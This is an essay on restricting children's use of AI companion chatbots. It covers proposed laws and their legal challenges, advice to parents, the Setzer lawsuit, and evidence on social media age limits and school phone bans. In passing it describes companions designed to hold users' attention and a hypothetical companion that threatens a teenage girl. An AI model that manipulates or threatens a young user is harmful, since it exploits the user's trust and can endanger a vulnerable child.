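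Critics point out that most under-16s can still get onto social media. The foundation's figures also support this, since they imply that 61% of those who previously had accounts still had at least one. Iyer, Haidt and Rausch reply that studies should measure accounts because the law restricts accounts, not viewing. Counting accounts is a fair way to judge whether companies are complying, but parents presumably care more about what their children see and do, where the declines are smaller.

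Researchers at Stanford also found a clear drop in account ownership after three months. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* cautions that whether this is a "win" depends on what one hoped the law would do. It lists more real-life activities in place of screen time and better mental health as eventual hopes, but would count a more direct effect as a win after only three months. It also cites platforms' removal of 4.7 million accounts belonging to an estimated 2.5 million children.

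One of the five studies found a much smaller decline for YouTube, which anyone can watch without an account, than for Snapchat, which generally requires one. Companions are more like Snapchat, because a chatbot usually needs an account to remember a user, and the GUARD Act would make accounts compulsory. An age limit might therefore work better for companions than it has for social media as a whole. But a teenager could easily switch to an obscure companion service that ignores the law, because she doesn't need her friends to move with her.

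### Objections to the GUARD Act

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that, among other objections, minors would lose chatbots that act as therapists, tutors or coaches. Lawmakers could address much of this objection by adding the coalition's exemption for therapeutic chatbots to the bill and stating clearly that ordinary tutoring chatbots are not companions.

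ITIF also complains that the bill gives parents no say. A mother who thought a companion would help her autistic son practice conversation could not give permission. Supporters can reply that few parents can monitor hours of private chat, and that the product may change after they consent. But ITIF's objection is stronger here than it would be against a minimum age for Instagram, because the collective action problem is weaker for companions. Adam's Law gives parents more say by letting them relax its default limits or, if the child is under 16, block access.

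Its objections about age verification and free speech overlap, because adults would have to identify themselves before talking to a companion. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Supporters can cite that decision, but the Court relied on the fact that minors have no right to see such material, and most conversations with companions are not pornographic. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, even though the state argued that the games harmed them.

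The GUARD Act seems to have been written with a legal challenge in mind. It declares that protecting children from companions is a "compelling governmental interest", which the government must show when courts apply their strictest test to a restriction on speech. The government must also show that no less restrictive law would achieve the same goal, which could be difficult because opponents could point to Adam's Law as an example.

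Design rules are also open to First Amendment challenges. EFF argued that SB 243 was too broad and would invite such lawsuits, ArcaMax reported. A rule against "excessive praise" regulates what a chatbot can say. Supporters can answer that these rules govern a product's behavior, not anyone's opinions. That argument fits time limits and a ban on push notifications well, but a company could plausibly argue that the words its chatbot generates are speech.

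## What parents and schools are asked to do

Lawmakers are still working out how to restrict AI companions, so for now parents have to make most of the decisions about their children's use of them. In a November 2025 essay, published as families were starting their holiday shopping, Haidt and Rausch told parents not to give children AI companions or AI toys, such as dolls and stuffed animals with chatbots inside. They recommended ordinary toys, sports equipment and experiences that would strengthen children's relationships with people they see in person.

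The advice works well for toys, because a six-year-old can't get a talking bear unless an adult buys it. But a 15-year-old can open a free companion account on her own in minutes. Her parents need a rule about presents and also one about use, which the essay doesn't suggest.

Haidt (2026) has since said more about toys on his own, in an April 2026 TED talk. He pointed out that a chatbot in a teddy bear always responds, while parents are often busy, and he fears that a young child might become attached to the chatbot at the expense of the parents. This is plausible, but he cited no study of children who own such toys. He advised giving children nothing that "conveys that it understands the child or that it cares." He was clearly talking about chatbots, though taken literally his advice would also exclude a doll with a recorded "I love you".

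McLean gives parents a longer list:

- Explain to children what companions are and how they work, including that companies build them to hold users' attention.
- Extend screen-time rules to companions, with no access before 18.
- Ask other parents, schools and youth groups whether children are using companions, and how it affects them.
- Ask schools how they handle AI, and press companies and lawmakers for better protection.

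Apart from the age limit, this is sensible advice even if companions are less harmful than she fears. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) is more flexible about age. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), it calls companions unsafe for children and urges parents to consider removing access. But it advises parents to discourage teenagers from using companions "until they are mature enough", and to discuss the benefits as well as the risks. Parents can judge a child's maturity better than a company or a court can, although a teenager can keep disputing that judgment more easily than she could dispute her age.

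### The Setzer case

McLean, citing Sewell Setzer's mother and her lawsuit, writes that his parents waited until he was older to let him use the internet and warned him about bullying and predatory strangers. His mother thought Character.AI was just a game. The restrictions on his device did not block the app because it was rated 12+ at the time.

His parents noticed something was wrong and took him to a therapist, who suggested less screen time. But none of them knew he had become attached to a chatbot. He paid for a $9.99 subscription with a card he normally used for school snacks. His parents learned how deep the attachment was only after his death.

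Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the lawsuit in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was responsible. The case still shows that parents can enforce a rule against companions only if they recognise one. The Setzers relied on the app's age rating, which turned out to be far too low and later rose to 17+. McLean's first piece of advice, to talk about how companions work, might have helped by alerting the family to a danger that didn't involve a stranger.

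Many parents know little about their children's use of AI. In a 2024 Common Sense Media survey, only 37% of parents whose teenagers had used generative AI thought their child had used it. The question covered every kind of use, including homework, so parents may be even less likely to know about a chatbot girlfriend.

### Secrecy and trust

Strict rules could make this worse. The Digital Wellness Lab cites a warning that children who get around bans may find it harder to seek help when something goes wrong. A girl whose AI companion starts threatening her may tell no one if she expects to lose her phone. AACAP also says privacy is part of what attracts teenagers to companions.

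For *Behind the Bans* (2026), Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving spoke to 61 people aged 14 to 22 about restrictions on phones and other technology. Participants described an enforcement "arms race" between students and school staff, which could weaken trust and lead to harsher punishments. Parents who search a teenager's phone every night might end up in a similar contest.

Teenagers keep secrets even when there is no ban. Sewell's parents had not forbidden Character.AI, and he still didn't tell them about the relationship. AACAP recommends limits and monitoring alongside open conversation. Parents can also give a child less reason to hide by promising not to punish them for asking for help. The concern that a ban will lead teenagers to hide their use is a good reason to avoid harsh penalties, but it doesn't do much to justify having no rule.

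### Smartphones, social media and agreements among parents

The November essay doesn't mention the four norms, so readers have to work out how they apply to companions. The norm against smartphones before high school is easy to apply. AACAP notes that people usually use companions on smartphones, so a child without one has fewer opportunities for long private chats. But she could still use a tablet or a computer. The norm also stops applying at about 14, the age when Sewell began using Character.AI.

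Some evidence now suggests that parents can delay smartphones by acting together. In *Smartphones and children's mental health*, Veramendi (2026) studied Britain's Parent Pact, in which parents at the same school pledge not to give a child a smartphone before age 14. At one junior school, smartphone ownership in the final year fell from 75% to 12% within a year. He compared 329 English primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed with similar schools where fewer than 5% had. The number of pupils with recorded social, emotional and mental health needs fell by about 8% relative to the comparison schools. Disability claims for children's psychiatric conditions in the same communities fell by about 6%.

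These effects are large for a pledge that costs almost nothing. Parents who sign may also be making other changes at home, and Veramendi knows who signed the pledge but not who kept it. But he found larger effects among younger children, whose parents could still delay their first phone, and no change in depression among nearby adults. Both findings make phones a more likely explanation, though the data cover only two years.

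An agreement among families about AI companions would probably achieve less than one about phones. A teenager who gives up a companion may miss it badly, and it wouldn't be any easier if her friends gave theirs up too. Other families also can't see whether she is keeping to the agreement, because a conversation on a laptop at midnight is easier to hide from classmates than a phone.

Parents would still benefit from talking to each other, since they could agree on what children may use at each other's houses or warn each other about a new app.

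Following the norm of no social media before 16 keeps a child away from chatbots inside social networks, such as Snapchat's My AI, but not from Character.AI or ChatGPT. A family therefore needs a separate rule for companions, and probably another for general-purpose chatbots. Rausch has not said what that last rule should be.

### Phone-free schools

Rausch returned to the third norm in September 2026 with *Are Phone-Free Schools Working?*, a review he co-wrote for After Babel that, according to its subtitle, covers evidence "on all sides, across multiple outcomes". *Cell Phone Bans and The Anxious Generation Revisited* (Kraft, 2026) reports that 46 states have restricted phones in schools. The results so far are mixed.

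The largest study of test scores, *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026), appeared two months after the After Babel review and followed about 3.3 million American students. Strict bans, in which students lock their phones in pouches, raised annual progress in reading and math by about 0.01 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to one or two extra weeks of teaching a year.

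In *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, Barshay (2026) objects that researchers usually consider even a gain ten times as large to be small. Thomas Kane, who co-wrote the study, told her that a pouch costs only about $25, while tutoring can cost thousands of dollars per student. The pouches may be good value, but they will not transform a school's results.

In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) found that bans had an average effect on test scores close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. In the first year of a ban, students' wellbeing fell and disciplinary incidents rose. In later years, the effect on wellbeing became positive and the disciplinary problems faded. They found little evidence of an effect on attendance, online bullying or self-reported attention in class.

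Early evidence on statewide bans is no more encouraging about mental health. In *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, Saffer (2026) found no sign of improvement among 14- to 17-year-olds, though he had little data from after the bans began. Many schools also struggle to enforce their rules. In *A year later what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*, Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) report that teenagers' phone use at school rose during the 2025–26 school year, even though nearly all schools had some kind of ban. It rose least in schools with the strictest policies.

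Some students do notice a social benefit. A 14-year-old boy told the Center for Digital Thriving that his classmates were talking more and "making new friends." If phone-free schools help lonely children make friends, they might make AI companions less appealing, but these studies did not test that.

The research can't show whether a rule against companions would work. A school ban lasts for a few hours in a supervised building, while a teenager can talk to a companion all night in her bedroom. Saffer found that students did not make up for lost screen time after school, which is mild evidence against the idea that children always find a way to replace what adults restrict. But a teenager may try harder to replace a character she misses than to replace scrolling.

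### AI in classrooms

A school that collects every phone can still give pupils a chatbot on the laptops and tablets it issues. Prinstein and Evans (2026) point out in *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* that such devices are now common. Schools therefore need a separate policy on AI, and Rausch has not proposed one. The closest he has come is *An EdTech Tragedy*, a March 2025 After Babel post with Haidt about a UNESCO book on the damage done by educational technology during the pandemic. The post suggests that he is wary of screens in education, but video lessons are very different from a chatbot that explains algebra.

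Haidt has been much clearer. *Why You Should Be a Techno-Skeptic*, the post in which he shared his TED talk, lists three principles: protect brain development through puberty, put people and books before screens in education, and beware of artificial relationships for minors. In the talk, he said that students with access to AI were handing their critical thinking over to it. He wants elementary schools to stop giving each child a device, although he would welcome one that ran only lessons from Khan Academy, an educational nonprofit. He admitted he couldn't prove that classroom devices had caused the fall in American test scores.

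On a World Economic Forum podcast, Haidt argued that adults may benefit when AI makes a task easier, but that children "have to do hard things thousands of times." This is a good argument against letting a chatbot write a pupil's essay, but a weaker one against a chatbot that asks her questions and makes her do the writing.

McLean, who warns about AI companions on After Babel, believes that AI can support learning, and she founded a company that uses it to analyse and improve classroom discussions. She therefore has a commercial interest in AI in schools, but her position is coherent, since a tool that helps a teacher run a discussion isn't presented as anyone's friend. She advises parents to ask schools about AI. They could ask whether the chatbots on school laptops retain information about pupils, and what happens when a pupil confides in one.

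### Free play and time with friends

The fourth norm needs the least change. By age 11, more than 60% of American children have a smartphone, while about half can't leave the family's property alone, according to an Institute for Family Studies survey described in City Journal's *Do School Phone Bans Work?* (2026). A child who has a smartphone but can't go out alone can talk to a chatbot more easily than visit a friend.

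Rausch has written about why children stay on screens, though not in connection with AI. In *What Kids Told Us About How to Get Them Off Their Phones* (2025), he, Haidt and Lenore Skenazy, who campaigns for children's independence, argued that many children would rather play with their friends in person if adults gave them the freedom to do so. They questioned the common explanation that children stay on screens because they are addicted to technology.

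This is a stronger basis for advice than the disputed claim that AI companions replace human relationships, because a child benefits from an afternoon with friends whether or not that claim is true. Nobody seems to have tested whether more free play makes children less interested in companions, but the play is good for them even if it doesn't.

Agreements among parents are also more useful here than they would be for AI companions. If four families let their children go to the same park after school on Fridays, each child has someone to play with, and everyone can see whether the plan is working. A child who is shy or bullied by classmates may need more help. In a 2024 After Babel post, Kevin Stinehart urged schools that go phone-free to start a play club too, which would at least give that child a regular time and place to meet other children.
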